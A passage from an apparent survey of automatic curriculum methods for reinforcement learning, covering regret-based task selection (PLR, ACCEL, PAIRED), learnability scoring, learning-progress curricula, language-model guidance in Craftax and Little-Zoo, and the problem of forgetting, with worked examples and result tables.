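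Agents trained with Robust PLR nevertheless solved significantly more unfamiliar test mazes than those trained with either original PLR or random sampling, after the same number of policy updates. Both versions of PLR overtook PAIRED's published results with less than a tenth of the training. Choosing among random mazes also produced complex layouts much sooner than PAIRED's trained generator did.

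The other experiment used a car-racing simulator in which the learner sees an image of the track around the car. The generator draws a closed track by placing up to 12 points that shape its curves. After training, Jiang and colleagues tested the learners on replicas of 20 Formula One tracks, which are too intricate to draw with 12 points. Random sampling did moderately well, partly because the learner gets rewards all along the track and random tracks sometimes include hairpin turns. Robust PLR did better than both random sampling and original PLR, although it updated the policy on only half of its attempts. It also beat the simulator's best previously published driver, which had trained for more than 400 times as many steps.

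PAIRED did poorly because its generator drifted to simple tracks that suited the antagonist. Practice on these tracks taught the learner habits that failed even on simple tracks. The two agents' returns can differ even when neither drives well, so the generator could then earn its reward without making the tracks harder.

A hybrid called REPAIRED kept PAIRED's generator but trained each agent only on replayed tracks with high estimated regret. This prevented much of the decline, and the hybrid significantly outperformed PAIRED. It still did worse than random sampling, so better curation did not make up for the tracks PAIRED's generator produced.

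### Editing high-scoring tasks

Random generation becomes less useful as the learner improves, because few random tasks are still hard enough to teach it anything. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, proposed making new tasks from old ones that scored well. Their method is called ACCEL, for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It adds one step to robust PLR:

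1. The program replays a stored task with a high score and updates the policy.
2. It makes a few random edits to that task, such as adding or removing walls.
3. The learner attempts the edited task without a policy update, and the program computes its PVL.
4. If the score is high enough, the edited task joins the store, where the program may later edit it again.

In mazes, ACCEL starts from empty rooms, and structure accumulates because each edit builds on a layout that already scored well. This assumes that small changes to a task usually change its regret only a little. A single wall can violate that assumption by sealing off the goal, but such a maze gets a low score and doesn't enter the store.

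Learners trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of the standard test mazes, while those trained with PLR, the next best method, solved fewer than 80%. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's learners succeeded 53% of the time, PLR's succeeded 25% of the time, and the other methods' learners failed. Successful learners had found a general strategy of following the wall on their left.

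Parker-Holder and colleagues ran a harder test with a two-legged walking robot. Eight numbers, including stump height and pit width, set the terrain, and many settings are too difficult to be useful. ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible performance on the test terrains, almost three times PLR's result. In a version with five numbers, the test terrain combined high stumps, wide pits and rough ground. ACCEL's learners crossed it in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for PLR's.

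ACCEL did not explicitly reward difficult or unusual terrain, but its store contained more and more of this extreme terrain. POET, an earlier evolutionary method, had reached comparable terrain using a novelty bonus and hand-set limits on difficulty. ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulation steps as POET.

The score explains only part of these gains. Adding editing to PLR while keeping random starting tasks improved the results, and starting from simple tasks improved them further. On the walking robot, the simple start mattered more than the editing. ACCEL and PLR both rank tasks by estimated regret, so much of the difference between them comes from which tasks are available to rank.

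### What the scores measured

PLR and ACCEL could succeed even if their scores were inaccurate, so Rutherford and colleagues checked the scores directly. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot with a laser range sensor drives to a goal among obstacles. They ran the best learner trained by PLR with MaxMC on random tasks and collected 2,500 of them, with equal numbers in ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. They then ran the learner again on each of these tasks and compared the scores with its success rate p and with p(1 − p), which they call learnability.

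MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that many tasks the learner had already mastered ranked beside tasks it solved half the time.

Much of the learners' practice under PLR and ACCEL went to tasks they could already do. Averaged over training, learners succeeded on about 85% of attempts at the tasks in PLR's store and on 94% to 97% of attempts at those in ACCEL's. The average learnability of these tasks was only 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25.

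Rutherford and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value estimates are the cause. The robot sees only its immediate surroundings, so it can't easily predict how a task will end. A small calculation supports this. Suppose the learner can't tell tasks apart and makes the same prediction, v, for all of them. A task with success rate p then has an average PVL of p(1 − v), which rises steadily with the success rate. MaxMC is 1 − v on every task the learner has ever solved, however often it solves it. With v at 0.7, the scores would be:

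| Success rate | Average PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Average PVL equals learnability when value predictions are perfect, as in the six-task table, but ranks mastered tasks first when they are uninformative. Real value estimates lie between these extremes, which fits the weak, noisy correlation in the experiment.

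Rutherford and colleagues used the 1 − p score, restricted to solvable tasks, as an oracle because it is very close to true regret in this simulator. It matched the best method in the study. So maximizing regret was a sound objective here, and the usual methods fell short because they maximized something other than regret.

### Learnability as an objective

The oracle isn't available in most settings, because a program usually can't tell which tasks are solvable. Rutherford and colleagues instead proposed ranking tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt ends in a success the learner can learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product can be read as an expected improvement.

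If a task has no randomness, a single success proves that the best possible success rate is 1, because the same actions would work every time. The second factor, 1 − p, is then the true regret, and learnability is regret multiplied by the chance of success.

A simple model of training leads to the same formula. Suppose one adjustable number, z, determines the success rate on a task through the standard S-shaped curve:

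p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). A policy gradient step of size η changes z by about ηp(1 − p) on average, which raises the success rate by that change times the slope, or about η[p(1 − p)]². The task with the highest learnability therefore gives the largest immediate gain. A success rate of 50% rises about 28 times as fast as one of 5%. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier derived the formula for two simple kinds of learner.

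Frontier and Coin toss tie for the highest score at 0.25. Near-copy scores 0.24, and Mastered, Distant and Impossible score 0. These scores match the PVL column in the earlier table, but here the program measures p directly instead of relying on the learner's predictions. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with only two outcomes, which excludes Coin toss.

That limit doesn't exclude the two T-shaped mazes that cause regret stagnation. A learner that can't tell them apart and turns at random succeeds half the time in each, so both get the highest possible learnability. A curator that ranks by learnability could get stuck on them much as one that ranks by regret does.

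### Sampling for Learnability and its worst-case tests

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) uses this score to select training tasks. In the single-robot experiments, SFL drew 5,000 random tasks after every 50 policy updates, ran the current learner on all of them, and kept the 100 with the highest learnability. The learner trained only on those until the next draw. The selected tasks had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22. Such tasks were rare, since the average learnability of all the random tasks was 0.01.

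Measuring success rates takes many extra attempts, but these take little time in a simulator that runs thousands of tasks at once, and they require no policy updates. A single-robot run took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR. In a slow simulator, the extra attempts could take much longer.

Researchers usually test learners on a few hand-designed tasks, which may not reveal where a learner is weak. Rutherford and colleagues added a test that finds each learner's worst cases. They sampled 10,000 random solvable tasks, ran the learner ten times on each, and selected the few percent with the lowest success rates. They then ran the learner again on those tasks and reported the new success rate. The second run is necessary because some tasks are selected only because the learner had bad luck in the first ten attempts.

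All methods did about equally well on average over the 10,000 single-robot tasks. On the worst tasks, SFL's learners did better than those of PLR, ACCEL and random sampling, and only the oracle matched them. In grid mazes, the methods again performed similarly on hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst cases. SFL also did best in navigation with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task.

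Further tests supported the view that the gains came from the score. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. The exact shape of the formula mattered less. A score that treated all tasks with success rates between 0 and 1 as equal did worse than p(1 − p), but still beat the older methods in both simulators where it was tested. Moving the score's peak from a 50% success rate to 60% slightly improved results in robot navigation, while moving it to 99% gave poor results.

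### Solvable tasks with no successes yet

Learnability gives Distant and Impossible the same score, 0, although the learner could eventually solve Distant. If a learner always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, every task has a learnability of 0 and the curator has no basis for choosing among them. Training could then stall even if many of the failed tasks are solvable. A curator that maximized true regret would still choose the failed tasks that have solutions.

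The problem also affects tasks the learner rarely solves. A learner with a true success rate of 5% fails ten out of ten attempts about 60% of the time, and the program then scores the task as if it were impossible.

One answer is that practice on easier tasks will eventually produce a first success on harder ones. This works if difficulty rises smoothly, as when ACCEL adds walls one at a time, but less well if a task requires a skill that easier tasks don't. Mead and colleagues tested such a case with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the learner can ignore both, since only a few have a door that blocks every route to the goal. SFL did poorly on test mazes that required the key. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because SFL uses only whether an attempt succeeded and ignores what happened along the way. Another reason may be that early successes on these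 mazes are rare.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) deliberately trains the learner on tasks it has not solved. These are safety problems, such as keeping a car from crashing under different road conditions, and nobody knows in advance which conditions allow a safe policy. In a simulator without randomness, one safe attempt proves that a task is solvable, while a failure may only mean that the policy is still weak. Yu and colleagues train a classifier on these outcomes to estimate which tasks are solvable.

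The learner then practices on tasks from three sources: the original distribution, tasks it once solved but now handles badly, and tasks the classifier currently marks as unsolvable, in case the learner can solve them after all. Of the six tasks, the third source would include both Distant and Impossible. Some practice would be wasted on Impossible, but the other two sources limit how much. Under return minimization, Impossible can take over training completely.

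The method taught the learner to stay safe in over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than the best existing method did. In one test, a hopping robot started over a gap between two platforms and had to recover. Once the robot was safe elsewhere, it spent a third of its practice on the gap and eventually learned to recover. PAIRED, ACCEL and SFL did not concentrate practice there as effectively. When So and colleagues removed the practice on apparently unsolvable tasks, the learner became safe in significantly fewer conditions.

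### Newer estimates of regret

Other researchers have kept regret as the objective and tried to estimate it better. Mead and colleagues argue that PVL is poorly suited to finding difficult tasks, because it is high when an attempt goes better than predicted, and an attempt at a difficult task is more likely to go worse. MaxMC needs at least one very good attempt, which is also unlikely on a difficult task. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), gives high scores to attempts in which the learner reached a promising position and then wasted it.

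Suppose a learner in a maze starts with a predicted return of 0.3. It gets close to the goal, where the prediction rises to 0.9, but then turns away and runs out of time, so its actual return is 0. If the maze has no randomness, another policy could repeat the same moves up to the position near the goal and then do at least as well as the current policy does from there. So if the prediction of 0.9 is accurate, the best possible return is at least 0.9.

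MNA applies this reasoning to every stretch of an attempt. Let Bₜ(k) be the reward collected in the k steps after time t plus the predicted return from the position reached, all discounted back to time t. For a stretch of n steps, the estimate is

Gₜ(n) = [the highest of Bₜ(0), Bₜ(1), …, Bₜ(n)] − Bₜ(n)

This is the drop from the best position in the stretch to the position at its end. MNA averages these drops over all starting times and over stretches of different lengths, with less weight on longer ones. Because predictions can be too optimistic, an unsolvable task could get a high score. MNA therefore sets the score to 0 if the learner has never solved the task, so the learner still gets no practice on Distant.

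The earlier calculation shows how MNA differs from PVL. If the learner predicts v throughout every attempt, the drop is v when it fails and 0 when it succeeds, so the average is v(1 − p), apart from a constant factor. MNA therefore increases with the failure rate, as true regret does, whereas PVL, which is p(1 − v), increases with the success rate. If the predictions are accurate (v = p), both formulas give p(1 − p). The choice between them therefore matters most when the learner can't tell how hard a task is, as with a locked door it has not yet seen.

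In ordinary mazes, PLR and ACCEL both did better with MNA than with PVL or MaxMC. The difference was larger in mazes that required the key, where PLR did extremely poorly with the older scores but was the best curator with MNA.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep PVL and add two terms to it. One is the error of a separate network that predicts what the learner will observe next. Cho and colleagues reason that part of regret comes from not knowing how the world responds to actions, which PVL misses. The estimated difficulty of a task is

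difficulty = PVL + α × (average error in predicting the next observation)

where α sets the weight of the new term. Unlike the scores above, this one can be positive on a task the learner has never solved. That gives Distant a chance of being chosen if its world is unfamiliar, but it gives Impossible the same chance.

The other term, co-learnability, estimates how much practice on one task helps with others. After the learner trains on a task, the program measures the average drop in estimated difficulty across the tasks replayed next and credits the first task with that drop. This measure is rough because several tasks may have contributed to the drop. PVL and learnability score each task by itself and leave out such effects.

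Cho and colleagues used these scores in ACCEL's loop of replaying and editing. On 12 test mazes, their learners did at least as well after 10,000 policy updates as learners trained with ACCEL and other methods did after 20,000. Training took about 14 hours, compared with 27 for ACCEL. On the walking robot, 15% of the stored terrain was in the most difficult category after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL had stored none that difficult after 20,000.

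Both new terms helped. The average success rate in the mazes was 70% with both, 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. When the prediction error had 100 times its usual weight, the rate fell to 7%, so prediction error is useful as a correction but a poor objective by itself. The researchers reported results at 10,000 updates partly because performance fluctuated in longer runs, so the advantage may be mainly in speed.

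### Language models that pose problems

Generators for language models also aim at intermediate difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model is both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. An environment checks each proposed task and turns it into a problem with a known answer. The proposer gets a reward for the problem's learnability. The model needs no human-written problems.

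"Learnability" can also mean the common reward described earlier, which is 1 minus the solve rate for problems the solver gets right only sometimes. This reward is closer to regret than p(1 − p) is. With eight attempts per problem, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times, whereas p(1 − p) is higher for the problem solved four times. Rutherford and colleagues tried a score of the same shape, which performed as well as p(1 − p) in robot navigation but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

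The number of attempts also affects which problems pay best. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n independent attempts, the writer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term subtracts the cases in which every attempt fails and the writer gets nothing. The reward is highest at these success rates:

| Attempts per problem | Success rate with the highest average reward |
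|---|---|
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 6% |

With more attempts, the writer can pose harder problems and still expect at least one success. The number of attempts therefore affects the difficulty the writer aims for as well as the amount of compute used. If the reward were p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, the best success rate would be 50% for any number of attempts above one.

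## Learning progress

Learning progress measures how much a learner's success rate is changing. It therefore distinguishes a task the learner is starting to master from one it can only guess at, such as predicting a coin toss, even if the learner currently succeeds half the time on both. MaxMC, PVL and learnability give both tasks the same score.

Write P(m, t) for the learner's performance on task m after t rounds of training, which is usually its success rate. Learning progress over the last k rounds is

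LP(m, t) = P(m, t) − P(m, t − k)

Absolute learning progress is the size of this change, |LP|, so a drop counts as much as an equal gain. Some generators instead treat any drop as 0. Ideally, a generator would rank tasks by how much the next round of practice will help, but nobody can measure that in advance. Most methods therefore assume that the learner will keep improving on the tasks where it has improved recently.

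| Task | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Near-copy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning progress excludes Coin toss without requiring anyone to know the best possible success rate. Near-copy scores the same as Frontier because the learner is getting better at gathering seven pieces of wood, even though that adds little to gathering six. OMNI, a later method, uses a language model to filter out such tasks. Distant scores zero because progress can't be measured before the first success. A generator that used only this score would never choose Distant, so most methods also give the learner some randomly chosen tasks.

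### From curiosity to curricula

Learning progress began as a way to make machines curious. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) traces it to a 1990 system that was rewarded for predicting its next observation badly, on the assumption that large errors meant there was much to learn. But a system rewarded for errors will seek out random noise, which it can never predict. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the predictor's improvement. The system then gets no reward for watching a dark room, which it can already predict, or a screen of white noise, which it never learns to predict.

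Schmidhuber later measured improvement as the number of bits a system saves when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. The old and new descriptions must cover the same data, since otherwise the saving could come from a change in the data. Similarly, a learner's success rate can rise without any progress if the latest mazes happen to be easier.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) brought the idea to robotics with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which steers a robot toward situations where its learning progress is greatest. In these systems, the learner also chooses what to explore. Matiisen and colleagues gave that choice to a separate teacher and tested this approach on decimal addition and Minecraft mazes.

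In Minecraft, a learner that practiced only the hardest maze made no progress, while the teacher's choices worked about as well as a hand-designed curriculum. The teacher's advantage was smaller in one version of the addition problem, where the lengths of the two numbers varied separately and uniform sampling was competitive.

### Estimating progress

A program has to estimate the learner's success rate from observed successes and failures. Suppose it compares the learner's last 25 attempts at Coin toss with the 25 before. The two success rates will usually differ by luck, and the absolute difference averages about 0.11. That is more than half of Frontier's real progress of 0.2. With 400 attempts in each group, the average falls to about 0.03. So the program needs enough data to exclude Coin toss.

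The program must also decide how far apart in time to make its two measurements. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, derived the trade-off. If the program averages n attempts at each of two times, Δ apart, the expected squared error in its estimate of the slope is approximately

2σ² / (nΔ²) + c²Δ² / 4

where σ² is the variance of a single result and c is the curvature of the success-rate curve. A short gap makes the first term large, because the estimate mostly follows the noise. A long gap makes the second term large, because the estimate misses recent changes in the slope.

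Kanitscheider and colleagues avoided relying on two snapshots by keeping two moving averages for each task. After each new measurement x of the success rate, the program updates them as follows:

p_fast ← (1 − a) × p_fast + a × x

p_slow ← (1 − a) × p_slow + a × p_fast

Here a is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old results fade. The slow average lags behind the fast one, and the difference p_fast − p_slow estimates learning progress. If the success rate rises by a constant amount s per update, the difference settles at s(1 − a)/a, so it is proportional to the rate of improvement.

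The estimate lags behind the learner. Suppose the success rate jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there, with a set to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Updates since the jump | p_fast | p_slow | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The learner stopped improving at the first update, but the task still has a positive score at the fourth. Real systems average over much longer periods, so their scores lag longer.

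Another common estimator fits a straight line to recent success rates and uses its slope. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes failures of a teacher that uses this method. The learner had three tasks: unlocking a door, unlocking it and picking up an object, and doing both when something blocks the door. Early in training, the learner had not yet earned any reward for unlocking the door, but 66% of its practice went to the two harder tasks. Sampling the three tasks equally would give the same share, and with every success rate at 0, the teacher had no basis for choosing better. About 500,000 steps into training, 90% of the practice went to the two easier tasks, which the learner had already mastered.

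### Progress in Minecraft

The largest early test of a progress-based curriculum was the Minecraft experiment by Kanitscheider and colleagues. In each task, the learner had five minutes to obtain a specified item from a set of 107. The items included dirt, which lies on the surface, and diamonds, which are rare and require a series of tools, each made from materials gathered with earlier ones.

The researchers chose progress over intermediate success rates partly because some Minecraft tasks can be completed only in certain worlds. A learner can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If 20% of worlds start there, its success rate can't exceed 20%, even after it has learned the task perfectly. A curator that favors intermediate success rates could keep selecting jungle planks, while one that favors progress would stop once the success rate leveled off.

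The table counts items that the learner could obtain more than 5% of the time.

| Training method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 17 |
| Uniform sampling, bonus for collecting any listed item | 43 |
| Uniform sampling, bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Absolute learning progress, bonus only for items not yet learned | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonus, which rewarded the learner for picking up useful items even when the current task named a different one. Choosing tasks by learning progress added about 12 more items. Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so the researchers report only one run per method, though they say results varied little between runs.

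Progress-based choice may also have helped in a way that the score doesn't measure. The more often the learner practiced an item, the more often it carried that item and could discover by chance what could be made from it.

### Progress summed over a whole run

So far, this section has treated learning progress as a score for choosing the next task. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) adds up progress over a whole training run and derives what a generator would achieve if it maximized the total.

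Suppose training lasts N rounds, and the designer gives each task m a weight w(m) for its importance. Take one task first. If its success rate goes from 0.1 to 0.3, then to 0.25, then to 0.6, the changes are +0.2, −0.05 and +0.35. They add up to 0.5, which is the final rate minus the initial one. This always happens, because each intermediate rate enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

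[P(m, 1) − P(m, 0)] + [P(m, 2) − P(m, 1)] + … + [P(m, N) − P(m, N − 1)] = P(m, N) − P(m, 0)

Multiplying by the weights and adding over all tasks gives

total weighted progress = Σₘ w(m)P(m, N) − Σₘ w(m)P(m, 0)

The generator can't affect the last term, which is the learner's performance before training. A generator that perfectly maximized total progress would therefore maximize the learner's final weighted performance. This differs from minimax regret, which minimizes the learner's largest regret on any task. A progress maximizer would leave performance on a task at 0 if the same amount of practice could produce a larger weighted gain on other tasks.

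Matiisen and colleagues noted a version of this identity in 2017. In their reinforcement learning version, the teacher's reward is the change in a task's score since the learner last practiced it. The rewards add up to the sum of each task's score at its last practice. This total doesn't change if the learner later forgets a task, so it exactly matches final performance only if the program measures every task at the end.

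### Why choosing the fastest-improving task falls short

Actual methods don't maximize the total. They look at one decision at a time, and they score each task only by the learner's recent progress on that task. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together make such a greedy choice optimal, provided that the estimates rank the tasks correctly:

1. All tasks have the same weight.
2. Practicing one task has no immediate effect, on average, on performance in any other.
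3. Practicing a task does not change how much progress later training can bring.

Unequal weights are easy to handle if the designer knows them, since the generator can multiply each task's expected progress by its weight. Violations of the other conditions are harder to correct. A single neural network usually handles all the tasks, so training on one can change its behavior on the others. Strictly speaking, the third condition almost never holds even for a single task, because a learner that has improved from 50% to 90% can gain at most 10 more points.

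The third condition also excludes the main reason for having a curriculum, which is that some skills make others learnable. Suppose two rounds of practice remain and three tasks have equal weight. Each round of practice on A raises its success rate by 0.10. A round on B raises its success rate by only 0.05, but it teaches a skill the learner needs to make any progress on C. After that, one round on C raises its success rate by 0.60.

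| Practice | First gain | Second gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B, then C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A greedy generator chooses A twice, because 0.10 is more than 0.05, and gives up more than two thirds of the possible gain. More accurate measurement wouldn't help, because its figures are already exact. If only one round remained, A would be the right choice. So the value of practicing B depends on how much training is left, which a record of past progress doesn't contain.

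The full value of practicing a task has three parts: the weighted gain on that task, the weighted changes it immediately causes in all the others, and the progress that the best later choices can then achieve. Progress-based methods estimate only the first part, using past performance.

How well past progress predicts future progress is an open question. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied it in an abstract setting where a program searches for shorter descriptions of a fixed string of data as it gets more computing time. They proved that the chance of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one, which supports moving practice away from tasks on which the learner has stalled. They expect their results to carry over largely to other kinds of progress, but the proof doesn't cover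 a learner practicing tasks. In the example above, C would show no progress for as long as the learner neglected B, so a long stall there would mean something different.

### Asking a language model what each task leads to

Pappalardo and colleagues tried to supply the missing parts by asking a language model which tasks help with which others. They used Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes equipment and descends through nine regions. They wrote 256 goals for it, ranging from seeing a cow to defeating monsters on the lowest floor.

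Before training, the language model judged, for every ordered pair of goals, whether learning the first would help the learner achieve or practice the second. It did this five times, with the goals in different orders, and the strength of each link is the fraction of those times that it answered yes. From the links, the program calculates each goal's downstream potential, D(m), which is high if the goal leads to important goals that the learner hasn't mastered. It then scores goals by

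score(m) = √|LP(m)| × [w(m) + D(m)]

with both terms in the brackets rescaled to be comparable. Progress on a goal with no weight of its own now counts if the goal leads somewhere important. In the two-round example, B would get credit for leading to C.

A separate readiness score covered goals on which the learner had had little or no success. For each of these, the language model named up to three other goals that the learner should be able to achieve first. As the learner got better at those, the program chose the harder goal more often. The learner could therefore practice a task like Distant before first succeeding at it. It would also practice Impossible, because the language model could not answer that a goal has no solution. Each adaptive method based 80% of its choices on its main score. The full method split the other 20% equally between the readiness score and uniform sampling.

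In one set of experiments, all the weight was on a single target goal, and the other 255 were available only for practice. The table gives average success rates over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Absolute progress alone | With the language model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods performed about equally well at the end of training, but the new one learned faster. Learners that practiced only the target had no success on any of the four targets at the end of training.

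The comparison puts the standard method at a disadvantage. With all the weight on the target, its score is 0 for every other goal, so it can't tell a useful stepping stone from a useless one. The researchers therefore also tested it with half the weight on the target and the rest spread over the other goals. This version learned to defeat the skeleton sooner, though still later than the new method. It did worse on the Dungeon and still failed at the wood and the furnace. Spreading the weight rewarded progress on every goal without identifying which progress would help with the target.

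The results have two other limitations. After trial runs, the researchers kept only the targets on which at least one method had some success by the end. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points around the 44% for the Dungeon.

Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. Without it, no method had any success at the wood or the furnace by the end. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers shuffled the goals' labels in the network of links, but in the successful shuffled runs for the Dungeon and the furnace, the links still happened to favor a prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe.

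The gains were smaller when all 256 goals had equal weight. With ordinary game actions, the new method was slightly ahead early on, but both methods reached similar success rates. In another version, where the learner could reuse behavior learned for one goal while pursuing another, the final success rate averaged 31.3% with the language model's judgments and 25.5% without them. Looking ahead may matter more when the learner can reuse its skills directly.

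In both versions, absolute progress alone still did better than uniform sampling and a curator that favored goals with success rates between 10% and 90%. That curator treated all rates in the range equally, so the result does not directly test absolute progress against p(1 − p).

### Predicting progress on unseen goals

Measuring progress separately for each task becomes impractical when there are many tasks. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 training attempts, uniform sampling gives each goal only 20 attempts. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to predict the learner's success rate from the text of the goal.

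The learner is a small language model that plays a text game called Little-Zoo. It can pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Whether a goal is possible depends on what the scene contains. For example, the goal of growing a lion is impossible in a scene without water, because no plants can grow. About 80% of the goals were impossible, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

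MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict success, trained on the outcomes of recent attempts. It also keeps older versions of this predictor. For any goal g, the estimated absolute progress is

|predicted success on g now − success on g predicted by the older version|

The program can calculate this for a goal the learner has never attempted. The predictor learns to represent similar goals similarly, so one success at growing a lion also raises its predictions for related goals.

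Among methods that didn't rely on experts to group the goals, only MAGELLAN brought the learner to 90% success in every category. On goals held out from training, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted a success rate of 0 for any goal it had no data on. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with an average error of 0.30.

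A method that used expert-made groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, so the program could discard them together. MAGELLAN explored by sampling goals uniformly, and the share of practice goals chosen this way fell from 100% to 20% during training. Because four in five goals were impossible, about 16% of practice still went to impossible goals when that share reached 20%.

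The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the learner was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and did about as well as the expert-made groups. When the learner had stopped progressing on every goal, all the progress estimates were equally uninformative, and the expert-made groups led to new progress sooner. MAGELLAN extends past progress to similar goals, but it doesn't predict that a goal will become learnable when nothing like it has improved yet.

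*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) takes a different approach to goals that the learner can't achieve right away. It gives the learner several episodes in a row on the same goal and counts only success in the last few, after the learner has had time to explore. The generator then selects goals of intermediate difficulty by this measure. A goal that the learner always misses in the first few episodes can still qualify, even if the learner's success rate on it hasn't changed over training.

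### Who sets the task weights

A generator that maximizes total progress maximizes final performance only under the weights the designer assigns to the tasks. Designers often care about one final task, but Matiisen and colleagues weighted all subtasks equally, assuming that the final task combines the skills of the others. They did not put all the weight on the final task because a new learner may have no success on it, which would leave the teacher without feedback.

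Even when every task has equal weight, the weight of an activity depends on how someone divided the world into tasks. The Craftax list has separate goals for killing one, two, four and eight monsters in the Dungeon, so that activity gets four times the weight of defeating a cow. In Little-Zoo, the stated objective is the average success rate over all goals. The highest achievable average is 20%, and picking up objects accounts for 16 of those 20 percentage points, so a learner that could do nothing else would get 80% of the highest achievable score. Gaven and colleagues also report success by category, which shows results on the rare carnivore goals much more clearly than the overall average does.

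Kanitscheider and colleagues changed the weighting in another way. They wanted the learner to acquire as many items as possible and cared little about perfecting any of them. So before calculating progress, they transformed each success rate p by

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

This function rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an increase from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. The function also breaks the tie between Frontier and Near-copy in the six-task example. Frontier gets 0.11 and Near-copy gets 0.07, because Frontier's success rate is lower. Coin toss stays at 0 because its success rate doesn't change.

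The transformation also changes the long-run objective. Changes in f(p) add up in the same way as changes in p, so a perfect maximizer of transformed progress would maximize the final sum of f(p) over all tasks. Since f(0.1) is 0.5 and f(1) is 1, raising two tasks from 0 to 10% is worth as much as raising one from 0 to 100%. This suits a project that counts any item above 5% as learned, but would be much less suitable for a designer who needs reliable performance.

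A generator that can write new tasks can also change which tasks are included in the sum. Each new near-copy on which the learner starts at 40% and soon reaches 100% adds 0.6 to total progress, so the total could grow without limit while the learner learns almost nothing new. The identity guarantees good final performance only if the tasks and their weights stay fixed.

### Forgetting and relearning

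Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new tasks. A generator that counts only gains gives a task no extra practice while its success rate is falling, and in Minecraft this led to repeated collapses in the number of items the learner could obtain. Kanitscheider and colleagues describe how a collapse could begin. The learner improves at collecting saplings, so the generator gives it more sapling tasks and it spends more time on the surface. It then improves at obtaining other surface items, which also get more practice. Meanwhile, it forgets how to obtain items underground. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number it can obtain drops sharply.

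After about 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the underground items began to show gains again, and the learner quickly recovered them before losing them in the next collapse. This version peaked at 79 items, close to the 82 reached with absolute progress, but it kept losing many of them. With absolute progress, a falling success rate immediately raised a task's score, and occasional practice was enough to keep old skills. Matiisen and colleagues also found that using absolute values improved almost all of their teaching algorithms.

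But absolute changes don't cancel when added up. Suppose one learner's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 0.8 and stays there, while another's also reaches 0.8 but falls to 0.4 before returning to 0.8.

| Measure | Total for the steady learner | Total for the learner that forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gains only | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Absolute progress | 0.8 | 1.6 |

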